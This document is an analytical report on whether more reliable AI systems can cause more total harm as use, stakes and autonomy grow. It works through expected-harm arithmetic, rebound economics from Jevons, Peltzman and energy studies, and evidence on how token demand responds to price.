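# Can more reliable AI cause more total harm? Failure rates, volume and stakes

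## The argument and the quantities in it

A more reliable AI system is less likely to fail on any given action, but whether total harm falls also depends on how much people use the system and what they trust it with. Suppose a system fails once in every million actions and performs one million actions a year, so it fails once a year on average. Engineers then improve it until it fails once in every ten million actions. Because it is cheaper and easier to trust, people use it for 100 million actions a year. It now fails ten times a year on average, even though each action is only a tenth as likely to fail.

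People disagree about whether use would grow that much and what else would change as it grew, but not about the arithmetic. A reader needs a few terms to follow this disagreement.

### Terms

An *action* is one unit of work by an AI system that can succeed or fail, such as a merged code change, a payment or a mile of driving. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one action causes harm. *Volume*, N, is the number of actions in a period. *Stakes*, L, are the loss if one action fails, in money or injuries or whatever unit suits the case. Volume times stakes is *exposure*: what people would lose if every single action failed. *Total expected harm*, H, is the failure rate times the exposure:

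H = p × N × L

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. A system with ten expected failures a year might have six in one year and fifteen in the next.

Because the three quantities multiply, so do their changes. In the opening case, the failure rate fell to a tenth, volume rose a hundredfold and stakes did not change, so harm rose by a factor of 0.1 × 100 × 1 = 10. A fourfold rise in volume and a threefold rise in the typical loss would also outweigh the same gain in reliability, since 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2, although neither rise would look alarming by itself.

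Real systems do many kinds of work at once, so H is the sum of p × N × L over all the kinds. Using averages instead can be very misleading. Suppose a system performs one million difficult actions a year and fails at one in a million of them. Its users then add 99 million easy actions a year, and it fails at one in 100 million of those. The average failure rate drops about fiftyfold, but no action has become safer and expected failures have nearly doubled.

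The multiplication comes from reliability engineering, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies it to language models. Broadwater sends a model the same prompt many times, at several levels of randomness, and counts the answers that break a safety rule or make no sense. The frequency of these failures is an estimate of p, which can be used to calculate how many failures to expect under sustained use. Models that scored similarly when each prompt was run only three times could differ substantially when Broadwater ran the prompts many more times. So a good score on an ordinary safety test may be a poor guide to p.

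### Total harm and three other measures

People who ask whether a technology has become safer may mean its total harm, the harm per action (p × L), the harm per person, or the chance of at least one disaster. These measures can differ, as a hypothetical example shows. An AI system adjusts the controls at a group of chemical plants, where a failure causes a toxic release. Over ten years, its makers cut the failure rate a hundredfold, while the operators use it ten times as often and connect it to much larger plants with more people living nearby.

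| | At first | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per adjustment | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Adjustments per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Loss from one release | $1 million | $50 million |
| People living nearby | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected harm per adjustment | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Chance of at least one release in the year | 63% | 9.5% |
| Expected harm per person per year | $100 | $250 |
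| Total expected harm per year | $1 million | $5 million |

The operator could truthfully report that harm per adjustment has halved and that a release has become unlikely, even though total harm has risen fivefold and a neighbour's share of it has more than doubled. If a million people lived around the larger plants, total harm would be the same, but harm per person would have fallen to $5.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because each action goes well with probability 1 − p and all N of them go well with probability (1 − p)^N. In the opening case, this chance rises from 63 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. This measure matters most where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because the first failure would do most of the damage.

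Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which lets each query to a language model have its own probability of producing a bad answer. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic. They are concerned that a developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public then sends it billions a day. A model can therefore pass its tests and still misbehave in use, even if neither the model nor the kind of question people ask has changed. They estimate the bad-answer probability of each test query, measure how the highest probabilities grow as the sample grows, and extrapolate. Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse. That accuracy is useful for a developer deciding what to patch, but coarse for judging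 whether a tenfold fall in the failure rate has outweighed a twelvefold rise in exposure.

Both formulas for "at least one" assume that failures are independent, but often they are not. *Correlated failure* means many actions failing together from one cause, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of firms share. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it changes how likely each possible number is. Take 100 million actions a year with a failure rate of one in ten million, which gives an expected ten failures a year. If the actions fail independently, there will almost certainly be around ten failures each year. If they can only fail all together, there is a one-in-ten-million chance each year that all 100 million fail, and otherwise none do. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that estimates built on it may look more certain than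 they are.

### Jevons and Peltzman

The worry that an improvement can defeat its own purpose is much older than AI. In 1865, when English leaders feared that the country would run out of coal, the British economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*. He thought that engines and furnaces that did the same work with less fuel would exhaust the coal sooner. He reasoned that the coal an industry burns is the number of its works times the coal each one burns. If a furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. Iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficient ones save. By his account, coal per ton of iron in Scotland had fallen to less than a third while the trade's total coal use had risen tenfold, which implies that iron output had grown more than thirtyfold. He also noticed that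 the earliest steam engine used hardly any coal in total, because it wasted so much that nobody could afford to run it. Similarly, an AI agent too unreliable for anyone to let near a bank account loses nobody any money, despite its very high failure rate.

Economists call the part of an efficiency saving that is lost to extra use the *rebound*. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use rises. This is called *backfire*, and only backfire is a true Jevons paradox. It seems to be uncommon. According to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, most economists who have studied modern energy markets find rather small rebounds. The owner of a more efficient car, for example, takes a few more trips but still burns less fuel. *The Economist*, in a 2025 article that Mint republished, called the full paradox "really quite rare", though it gave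 lighting as a real instance. A Babylonian oil lamp produced about 0.06 lumens per watt and a modern diode produces up to 110, and people have responded by lighting up whole cities at night. Farmers also became vastly more productive, but people can only eat so much, and the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 40 per cent around 1900 to under 2 per cent. The outcomes differ because demand for light responds more strongly to price than demand for food does.

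The economist Sam Peltzman was concerned with how carefully people use a thing, whereas Jevons was concerned with how much they use it. In 1975 Peltzman published a study of the safety equipment that the US government made compulsory in cars in the 1960s. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2021) lists this equipment as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. He found that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, so total road deaths did not fall. He argued that people who felt safer drove more aggressively. Economists call this *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he later said that the rules led to more accidents but made each one less harmful. The size of the effect is still in dispute. *Automobile safety regulation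 and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but far too little to cancel the benefit of the equipment.

Both ideas need some care when applied to AI. A factory owner pays for all the coal he burns, so a more efficient furnace saves him money. The user of an AI system may pay for only some of the harm it does, or none. That user cares about the *full price* of an action, which is its ordinary cost plus any expected loss or insurance premium the user bears. If strangers bear all the harm from failures, a lower failure rate saves the user nothing, and use will grow only if something else changes, such as the price, the law or the user's trust.

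### The four premises

With those pieces in place, the argument that more reliable AI can cause more total harm runs as follows.

1. As AI systems become cheaper, easier to insure and more reliable, people use them more.
2. People also give them higher stakes and less supervision.
3. Together these changes outgrow the fall in the failure rate.
4. The harm that AI avoids by replacing people does not cancel the harm it adds.

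Premises 3 and 4 alone imply that total harm rises. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to expect that rise and determine whether greater reliability caused any of it. Suppose that in the opening case users would have moved to 100 million actions anyway, because the price had dropped or their competitors were doing the same. At the old failure rate they would have had 100 failures instead of ten, so the improvement prevented 90 failures even though the total rose. An increase in both harm and reliability is therefore weak evidence that greater reliability caused the harm to increase.

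This makes premise 1 hard to test. Growth in AI use is easy to document, but testing the premise requires growth that follows a particular change in price, insurance or reliability, preferably while the other two stayed constant. Sellers' claims are weak evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot in early 2025 and American technology shares fell, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that "Jevons paradox strikes again" and predicted that use would skyrocket. Planet Money pointed out that he had investors to reassure. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on firms that use machines to evaluate their work, offers the idea only as a hypothesis. It proposes that firms will consume more evaluation in total if its cost and delay fall far enough, if they already have a large unmet demand for it, and if the other costs that come with it do not dominate.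 One of its examples is a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions and could now check them all. That tenfold rise in volume would exactly offset a tenfold gain in reliability, and volume could not rise further unless the firm found something else to check.

Testing premise 2 would require records of what users allow a system to do, and how closely they watch it, before and after it improves. These could include spending limits, access to live databases and the share of actions that a person approves in advance. An operator may have good reason to loosen a limit, such as having tested the system on the larger task and found that it can handle it, so the records also need to include failure rates on both the old and the new work.

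Premise 3 is about totals, so checking it requires knowing how many failures happened, how much harm each one did, and whether they were counted the same way in both periods. Publicity and better reporting can make incidents seem to increase when they have not. A very low failure rate is also hard to measure directly. If a system runs 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three in a thousand. To rule out a rate above one in ten million, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

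Premise 4 depends on a comparison with people. Some AI actions are *replaced work*, which a person would otherwise have done, and others are *new work*, which nobody would have done without AI. In the opening case, AI failures rose by nine a year. People who fail once in a million actions would cause nine failures in nine million actions. If just over nine million of the 99 million additional actions replaced work by such people, total harm would have fallen. So the premise holds only if a great deal of the work is new or the people replaced were already about as reliable as the AI. We need to know how the work divides between the two kinds before we can judge the change in total harm.

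### Harm and net benefit

Even if all four premises hold, they do not imply that anyone should stop using the system. Suppose each action in the opening case is worth $1 and each failure costs $100,000. At first the system produces $1 million of benefit and $100,000 of expected harm a year. After the improvement it produces $100 million of benefit and $1 million of expected harm. Most people would accept this tenfold increase in harm because the net benefit rises from $900,000 to $99 million.

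The economist David Henderson recalls in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that he raised a similar point from the audience when Peltzman first presented his results. He argued that being able to drive harder is itself a benefit, if only because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the safety rules had reduced deaths and injuries as intended, not weighing their costs against their benefits. The argument about AI is likewise limited to the amount of harm, and a case against deployment would also need to weigh that harm against the benefits.

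Sometimes that step is short because the benefits and harms fall on different people. In Peltzman's study, drivers got the time savings while pedestrians and motorcyclists suffered the additional deaths, and a net benefit is little comfort to the people harmed. The step is also short when a loss is too large for anyone to repair or compensate, since a high average benefit means little to people who may not live to receive it. Heavy use doesn't prove that the benefits exceed the harms either. Suppose an action is worth 20 cents to its user and carries an expected loss of a dollar, of which the user bears ten cents. The user gains ten cents each time and so has every reason to do it more, but the total effect across everyone is a loss of 80 cents.

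## When a lower failure rate raises total harm

Premise 3 is that use and stakes grow faster than the failure rate falls. Whether they do depends on how strongly people respond when AI becomes safer or cheaper, and standard demand theory shows how strong that response would have to be. The derivation below is this report's own and begins with the simplest case, in which volume changes but the stakes of each action stay the same.

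### The elasticity condition

A user deciding whether to run an action looks at its full price. Let m be the running cost, meaning fees, computing and any human checking, and let θ be the share of the loss that the user bears if the action fails. The full price is then

q = m + θpL

This is an old idea in the economics of dangerous products. Oi (1973), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, argued that demand for a risky product depends on its price plus the damage the buyer expects from it. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, uses a similar sum and points out that a well-informed buyer faces the same full price whether or not the seller is liable, because a liable seller adds the expected cost of injuries to the price. So θ includes losses that an AI company or an insurer pays for and then charges back to users, but not losses to strangers who are never compensated.

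Now suppose that volume responds to the full price with a constant elasticity ε, so that N is proportional to q^(−ε). Let r = θpL/q, which is the share of risk in the full price. If p falls by one per cent, the full price falls by only r per cent, because running cost has not changed. Volume therefore rises by εr per cent. Each action does one per cent less harm, so for small changes total harm changes by

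−(1 − εr) per cent

Better reliability by itself therefore raises total harm only if εr is greater than 1. Since r can't be more than 1, demand has to be elastic (ε above 1) and risk has to make up a large part of the price. With an elasticity of 1.2, r would have to exceed 83 per cent, which means the user would expect to lose more than $5 through failures for every $1 of running cost. With an elasticity of 2, the expected loss would have to be more than $1 for every $1 of running cost.

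Unlike a lower failure rate, a lower running cost always raises total harm. If m falls by one per cent, volume rises by ε(1 − r) per cent, but each action is no safer than before.

The share r shrinks as a system improves, so with elastic demand the same kind of improvement can raise total harm early on and lower it later. For example, demand might have an elasticity of 2, with a running cost of $1 per use and a loss of $100 per failure that the user bears in full. As the failure rate drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, total harm triples, because a system that hardly anyone would use has become usable. Total harm returns to its starting level when the failure rate reaches 0.1 per cent, and keeps falling as the rate drops further.

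For users who bear none of the loss, r is zero, so total harm falls in proportion to the failure rate. But they already used the system more than they would if they had to pay for the damage.

### A worked example

Suppose each run costs $1.00, one run in 1,000 fails, and each failure causes a $100 loss that falls entirely on the user. The full price of a run is then $1.10, of which the expected loss makes up 9 per cent. The table shows total harm as a multiple of its starting value after three possible changes. It uses two elasticities because values on either side of 1 are plausible. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites estimates from about 0.5 to 1.2 for rented cloud computing.

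| Change | Full price | Total harm if ε = 1.2 | Total harm if ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Failure rate five times lower | $1.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Running cost five times lower | $0.30 | 4.75 | 2.83 |
| Both five times lower | $0.22 | 1.38 | 0.72 |

Cutting the failure rate to a fifth saves the user only eight cents, so volume barely changes and harm falls by nearly 80 per cent. Cutting the running cost to a fifth saves 80 cents, and harm rises a great deal even when demand is inelastic.

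If running cost and the failure rate both fall by a factor of k, as in the last row, the full price also falls by a factor of k. Volume rises by a factor of k^ε and harm per action falls by a factor of k, so total harm changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). Total harm therefore rises if the elasticity ε is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

But total harm can rise even when the elasticity is below 1, if running cost falls much faster than the failure rate. With an elasticity of 1.2, running cost would have to fall about 3.7-fold to cancel a fivefold gain in reliability. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would have to fall about 7.9-fold.

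As in the opening case, the gain in reliability prevents harm even where the total rises. The lower running cost causes the rise in this example, and with an elasticity of 1.2, harm would have risen 4.75-fold without the gain in reliability.

That changes if risk accounts for a large share of the price. An insurer might charge $20 to cover an action that costs $1 to run, so r is about 95 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.2, εr is about 1.14, and a small improvement in reliability would raise total harm slightly if the insurer passed the saving on. The argument that reliability itself backfires is therefore most plausible for work where people avoid using the system because they fear failure rather than because of its running cost.

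### When stakes respond too

So far every action has had the same stakes. In practice, a user may start by letting an AI system handle small refunds and then, as it improves, let it handle large ones.

Suppose that every task is worth v to its user, who bears the whole loss if it fails. The user automates a task when v is greater than m + pL. The highest stakes the user will accept are therefore

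(v − m)/p

If p halves, this ceiling doubles, because the user will accept an expected loss of up to v − m on any task. A safer system therefore lets the user take on a task with higher stakes at the same expected loss.

What happens to total harm depends on how many bigger tasks are waiting. Let the number of tasks with stakes near L be proportional to L^(−a), where a is less than 2. A higher a means that large tasks are rarer compared with small ones. Adding up p × L over every task below the ceiling gives a total proportional to p times the ceiling raised to the power 2 − a. Since the ceiling is itself proportional to 1/p,

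H is proportional to p^(a−1)

If a = 0, there are as many tasks between $3,000 and $4,000 as between $1,000 and $2,000, and halving the failure rate doubles total harm. Suppose there is one task for each dollar of stakes, and each task is worth $3 and costs $1 to run. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the ceiling is $2,000, so the user automates 2,000 tasks with average stakes of $1,000 and expects $2,000 of harm. At one in 2,000, the ceiling is $4,000, so the user automates 4,000 tasks with average stakes of $2,000 and expects $4,000 of harm. Expected harm per task is $1 in both cases, because the tasks are half as likely to fail but their average stakes are twice as high. Total harm doubles because the user automates twice as many tasks.

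If a = 1, there are as many tasks between $2,000 and $4,000 as between $1,000 and $2,000. Halving the failure rate halves the harm from the old tasks, but the new ones add the same amount back, so total harm doesn't change. If a is above 1, total harm falls, though by less than the failure rate does. With a = 1.5, halving the failure rate cuts total harm by 29 per cent.

The value of a surely differs between kinds of work. Card payments of around $10 far outnumber those of around $10,000, which suggests that a is high for card payments and that total harm would fall. The value would be lower for work where the stakes are rarely small, such as running power stations. Anyone applying the result to a real case would need to count the tasks that users currently withhold from AI and record the stakes of each.

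Total harm stops rising once the user has no tasks left to automate. Suppose that in the a = 0 example no task has stakes above $10,000. Total harm rises until the failure rate falls to one in 5,000, when the user has automated everything and expects $10,000 of harm. Further gains in reliability then lower total harm, which returns to the original $2,000 when the failure rate is one in 25,000. The system therefore has to become 25 times more reliable before any further improvement reduces total harm below its original level.

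A lower running cost also leads the user to accept higher stakes. If the running cost m falls from $1.00 to $0.20 at the original failure rate, the user accepts stakes of up to $2,800 instead of $2,000, and total harm nearly doubles.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Constant elasticity is a convenient but strong assumption, because it means demand never saturates. Hull and Sattath use a straight-line demand curve instead. They study a proposal to make Bitcoin miners perform useful calculations, which would in effect subsidise those calculations. In one example, the elasticity starts at 3, the price falls by a sixth, and people buy 50 per cent more computing. Total electricity use rises by 20 per cent, even though the wasteful mining has stopped. But elasticity falls with the price along a straight line, and in this example it would reach 1 once the price had fallen by a third.

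The worked example changes considerably if the demand curve is a straight line. With the same elasticity of 1.2 at the starting price, volume can never exceed 2.2 times its starting level, even if the system is free. If running cost and the failure rate both fall fivefold, total harm falls to 0.39 times its starting level instead of rising to 1.38 times. A fivefold fall in running cost alone raises harm 1.87-fold instead of 4.75-fold. A fivefold fall in the failure rate alone still reduces harm to 0.22 times its starting level, because the price hardly changes. The claim that greater reliability alone seldom raises total harm is therefore fairly robust, but the claim that cheaper and safer AI raises it requires demand to stay elastic over the whole fall in price. Demand might do so if lower prices keep opening up new uses, but an elasticity measured from a small price change isn't enough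 to establish that.

In the stakes model, every task is worth the same, which is also unlikely. People tend to pay more for work on a $1 million contract than on a $1,000 one. Suppose a task is worth an extra 50 cents for each $1,000 at stake. In the a = 0 example, the ceiling on stakes is then $4,000 at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the rate falls to six in 10,000, the ceiling rises to $20,000 and total harm rises fifteenfold. At five in 10,000 there is no ceiling, because each extra $1,000 at stake adds 50 cents of expected loss, which the extra value covers. Stakes therefore rise much faster as the failure rate falls, but users also run out of tasks sooner.

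If a person would otherwise do the work, part of this extra value comes from avoiding that person's mistakes. A person who fails five times in 10,000 costs the user an average of 50 cents for each $1,000 at stake. After we subtract the harm those mistakes would have caused, the fifteenfold rise becomes a fivefold rise in added harm, and the added harm disappears once the AI is as reliable as the person.

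Fear of ruin has the opposite effect. A small firm that couldn't survive a $4,000 loss won't accept the risk just because the loss has become half as likely, so its ceiling rises more slowly than 1/p. However, a user who bears only a tenth of the loss will accept ten times the stakes. With a = 0, that means ten times as many tasks at ten times the average stakes, and so a hundred times the harm.

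Both models also assume that users know the failure rate. Geistfeld points out that it is hard to learn from experience that a product's risk of injury has doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, since nearly every use goes well either way. An equally large improvement would be just as hard to notice. Users may therefore not respond to a real gain in reliability by using the system more, in which case total harm falls in proportion to the gain. They may also believe in a gain that never happened. In the worked example, users who wrongly decided that the system never failed would use it 12 per cent more, and harm would rise by 12 per cent.

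The smooth response is a less accurate approximation when a rule or an insurer limits adoption. Suppose that in the worked example users want to run one million actions a year, but an insurer covers only a pilot of 50,000 until the failure rate falls to one in 5,000. The pilot does an expected $5,000 of harm a year. When the system reaches the target, the insurer lifts the limit, volume jumps to about 1.1 million and expected harm rises to about $22,000. The reliability gain has more than quadrupled total harm, although risk was never more than 9 per cent of the full price. Another fivefold gain would bring harm back below $5,000. The elasticity condition is a poor guide here because the change in harm depends mainly on how much demand the limit was holding back.

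A standard that stays in place can also lead to more total harm. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) describes a model by Fullerton and Ta in which the government already requires manufacturers to meet an energy efficiency standard. A new technology then makes the standard cheaper to meet. Appliances remain only as efficient as the standard requires, but they cost less to provide, so people use more energy. The AI equivalent would be a maximum failure rate that every company only just meets. If a better training method lets companies meet it at lower cost, and they take the whole benefit as savings, then p stays the same, m falls and total harm rises.

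Finally, users take time to respond. A software update can cut the failure rate overnight, while firms may need years to reorganise around a better system. In the worked example with both changes and an elasticity of 1.2, total harm would first fall to 0.20 of its starting level and only later rise to 1.38 times that level, so a study of the first few months would find a large reduction.

Lags also delay some of the harm while a technology keeps improving. Suppose running cost and the failure rate both halve every year, the elasticity is 1.2 and volume responds exactly one year late. Total harm grows by 15 per cent a year, as it would without the lag, but is only 44 per cent as large. If progress then stopped, total harm would more than double over the next year as volume caught up.

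### Rebound and backfire in energy economics

Energy economists have studied a similar problem for decades, with energy use in place of harm and miles driven or rooms heated in place of actions. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, derive the matching condition that better efficiency raises energy use only if a one per cent gain in efficiency raises use of the service by more than one per cent. They also stress that energy is only part of what a service costs. The cost of driving also includes the car, its maintenance and the driver's time. This is the role r plays for AI. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports, concluded that direct rebounds are likely to be smaller where energy is a small part of total cost.

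Efficient equipment often costs more too, which reduces the rebound. Condensing boilers in Britain, for example, cost £200 to £300 more than conventional ones, according to Dimitropoulos and Sorrell. More reliable AI may also cost more. If the fivefold improvement in the worked example added eight cents to the running cost, the full price would stay at $1.10, nobody would use the system more, and total harm would fall by 80 per cent.

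When economists measure how people respond to cheaper heating, cooling or driving, they usually find partial rebounds. Sorrell put the direct rebound for these household uses in rich countries below 30 per cent, and perhaps near 10 per cent for transport. He expected it to decline as demand saturates. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note, for instance, that people have little use for extra heat once a house is above 22°C. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (2015) selected more recent studies with stronger methods and found short- and medium-run rebounds of 5 to 40 per cent, mostly between 5 and 25. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, who wrote it, expect the long-run response to be larger but much harder to estimate.

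Even these estimates may be too high. Most of them are based on how people respond to fuel prices, and drivers may respond less to better fuel economy because they see the price of fuel every time they pay for it. Gillingham and colleagues cite evidence for this, although other studies disagree. AI users also see their bill more often than they see a failure, so they may respond less to reliability than to price. People who plan to drive a lot also tend to buy efficient cars, which can make it look as though efficiency caused the driving. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell report that in one study a method that ignored this overestimated the short-run rebound by 88 per cent, although other factors may have contributed. Firms with a lot of work for AI have the same reason to choose the most reliable system, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate the effect of reliability.

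Efficiency programmes occasionally backfire. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican scheme that paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent after a household replaced a refrigerator, and rose after it replaced an air conditioner. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new machines may have been larger or quieter, and the payments also left households with more money. New AI models likewise tend to differ from old ones in several ways, so if use jumps after a release, we can't tell from the jump alone how much of it was due to better reliability.

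The evidence is less reassuring for whole economies. People who save on petrol may spend the money on a flight, and cheaper energy can help energy-hungry industries grow. Stern found that estimates of this total rebound vary widely but that some recent studies put it around 100 per cent, a finding he thought needed more research. Santetti's *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) later estimated a rebound close to 100 per cent for the United States, with the energy savings gone within about three years. Its method counts a drop in energy use as an efficiency gain if economic activity and energy prices don't explain it, and then tracks what happens next. A mild winter could also cause such a drop, and the return to normal would look like a full rebound. Gillingham and colleagues see little support for backfire overall, though they admit that the effect on growth and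 innovation is poorly understood.

The economy-wide figures don't transfer easily to AI. Nearly everything people buy takes energy to produce, so money saved on energy almost always leads to some more energy use. Money saved on AI adds to harm from AI only if people spend it on more AI or on things that AI helps to make. Those purchases are a smaller share of spending for now, but the share would grow if firms put AI into most of what they produce.

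Sorrell's account of where backfire is most likely fits AI better. He thought backfire was more likely for technologies with many uses, especially when producers rather than consumers adopt them and when they are still at an early stage. His examples were steam engines and electric motors, which had large effects on productivity across the economy. Home insulation does little besides save energy, and AI looks much more like a steam engine. But Sorrell also found that rebounds grow when a technology saves labour, capital or materials along with energy. In the terms used here, those savings lower m. So even if AI closely resembles steam, the comparison is evidence about AI that gets cheaper and more useful as well as safer, and only weak evidence about the effect of reliability alone.

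## How much AI use grows when prices fall

Developers pay for language models by the *token*, a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. They pay for both the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes. Because sellers publish prices and some marketplaces publish quantities, the effect of price is the easiest part of premise 1 to test, much easier than the effects of insurance and reliability.

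To estimate a price elasticity, an economist compares how much people bought after a price change with how much they would have bought if the price had stayed the same. Nobody can observe the second amount, so the economist has to guess it, and a bad guess can change the estimate a lot.

### Three ways to get the number wrong

Counting switching between models as new demand overstates how much AI use grows when prices fall. If a company halves the price of a model and use of it triples, the elasticity for that model is well above 1. But if all the extra use comes from people switching from a rival's model, total AI use hasn't grown, so the elasticity for AI as a whole is zero.

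Switching to cheaper models also lowers the average price, even if no seller has cut its prices. Vercel's AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, which any company can download and run, handled 56 per cent of its tokens but took only 14 per cent of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. A token on a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much on average, and a developer who moved a task to an open-weight model could cut its cost by nearly 90 per cent. Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) similarly warns that an index of token spending can dip because list prices fell, buyers chose cheaper models or demand weakened.

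Growth in use that comes from better models is also easy to mistake for an effect of lower prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that developers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to more capable models. Whether the growth in use that year followed a huge price cut or almost none therefore depends on which price one uses. Some of the growth surely came from tasks that no earlier model could do.

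Finally, use may be growing for reasons unrelated to price. Suppose the price falls by 20 per cent in one quarter and use doubles. If the price cut caused all the growth, the elasticity is 3.1. But if use would have grown by 60 per cent anyway, the price cut added only 25 per cent, and the elasticity is 1.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026), written by its head of insights, reports that weekly use rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. If the fall in price had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be 3.4. But over the same period hundreds of new models came out, developers began running software agents, and OpenRouter gained customers, some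 of whom had presumably bought tokens elsewhere before.

Some published elasticities don't come from purchases. For example, the figure of 1.42 in a January 2026 paper by Zhang and Zhang comes from a simulation.

### Comparing sellers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues avoid two of these mistakes by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. Their data come from OpenRouter and from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They used the Azure records mainly to study which models firms use, and estimated elasticities from 32,539 daily observations of sellers on OpenRouter. In simplified form, their equation is

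log Q = −ε log P + seller's speed, delay and maximum text length + constants

Q is the number of tokens of one model that one seller processed in a day, and P is its price. In the preferred version, each model has a separate constant for each day, which removes the effects of the model's quality and any general surge in its use. Each seller of a model also has a constant, which removes lasting differences between sellers, such as a better reputation.

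Without the constants for models and sellers, the estimated elasticity is 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use. Comparing sellers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08, and the preferred version gives 1.11. The margin of error on the 1.11 runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the data don't establish that the elasticity is above 1.

The method still counts switching as demand. Developers can very easily switch between sellers of the same model, so the elasticity for AI as a whole should be well below 1.11. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited in the short run. They add that OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response isn't a customer's decision. Their estimate also covers only open-weight models, since sellers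 of closed models seldom change their prices.

The long-run response to lower prices may be different, because firms need time to decide whether and where to use AI. At the end of 2025, open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, but handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens. By late September 2026 they handled about 60 per cent, according to Walker. Better open-weight models must explain some of that shift, but buyers were also slow to act on a visible price difference.

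Demirer and colleagues also studied how new model releases affected use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, seems to have added to total use without taking much from other models. This gives some support to premise 1, although other events around the same dates could have affected the totals.

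### The OpenAI discounts of summer 2026

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 were closer to an experiment. The company had recently released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. From 27 July to 14 August it offered Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter, and on 30 July it also cut their list prices. For most of that period Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less, while Sol stayed at full price.

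According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol rose only 1.1-fold. The price cuts were so large that these increases imply elasticities of only about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Both elasticities include the effect of customers switching from other models.

Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from other companies' models. But a change in share is a poor measure of switching, because rivals lose share whenever someone else grows, even if they keep every customer. Suppose people used 1,000 tokens before the discounts, seven of them on Terra and Luna. The two models would reach a 7.8 per cent share at 78 tokens if customers only switched, with the total still at 1,000, or at 84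 tokens if all the extra use was new, with the total at 1,077.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Use of most other companies' models rose during the discounts, though Anthropic's fell, and some of the rise may have been ordinary growth. But even if nobody switched from other models, the extra use of Terra and Luna would have added less than 8 per cent to the total. Some of that could have come from people who had been buying directly from OpenAI and moved to OpenRouter for the discount.

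Daily use of Terra and Luna was 38 per cent higher in the six days after the discounts ended than during them. This doesn't show that a temporary price cut can create a lasting habit, because six days is too short to tell and OpenAI had also cut the list prices, so the two models were presumably still cheaper than at launch.

### The claim that the paradox broke

By November 2026, investors had begun to worry that cheaper tokens no longer led to higher spending. UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on MarketWatch's coverage, gives the main figures from an analysis OpenRouter published that month. Since the start of the year, token use had risen 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price had fallen by 83 per cent. OpenRouter's elasticity figure dropped from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, then to 1.2 in the fourth quarter to date.

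Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, described the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero", but an elasticity of 1.2 is far from zero. If it held, halving the price would raise use 2.3-fold and spending by 15 per cent.

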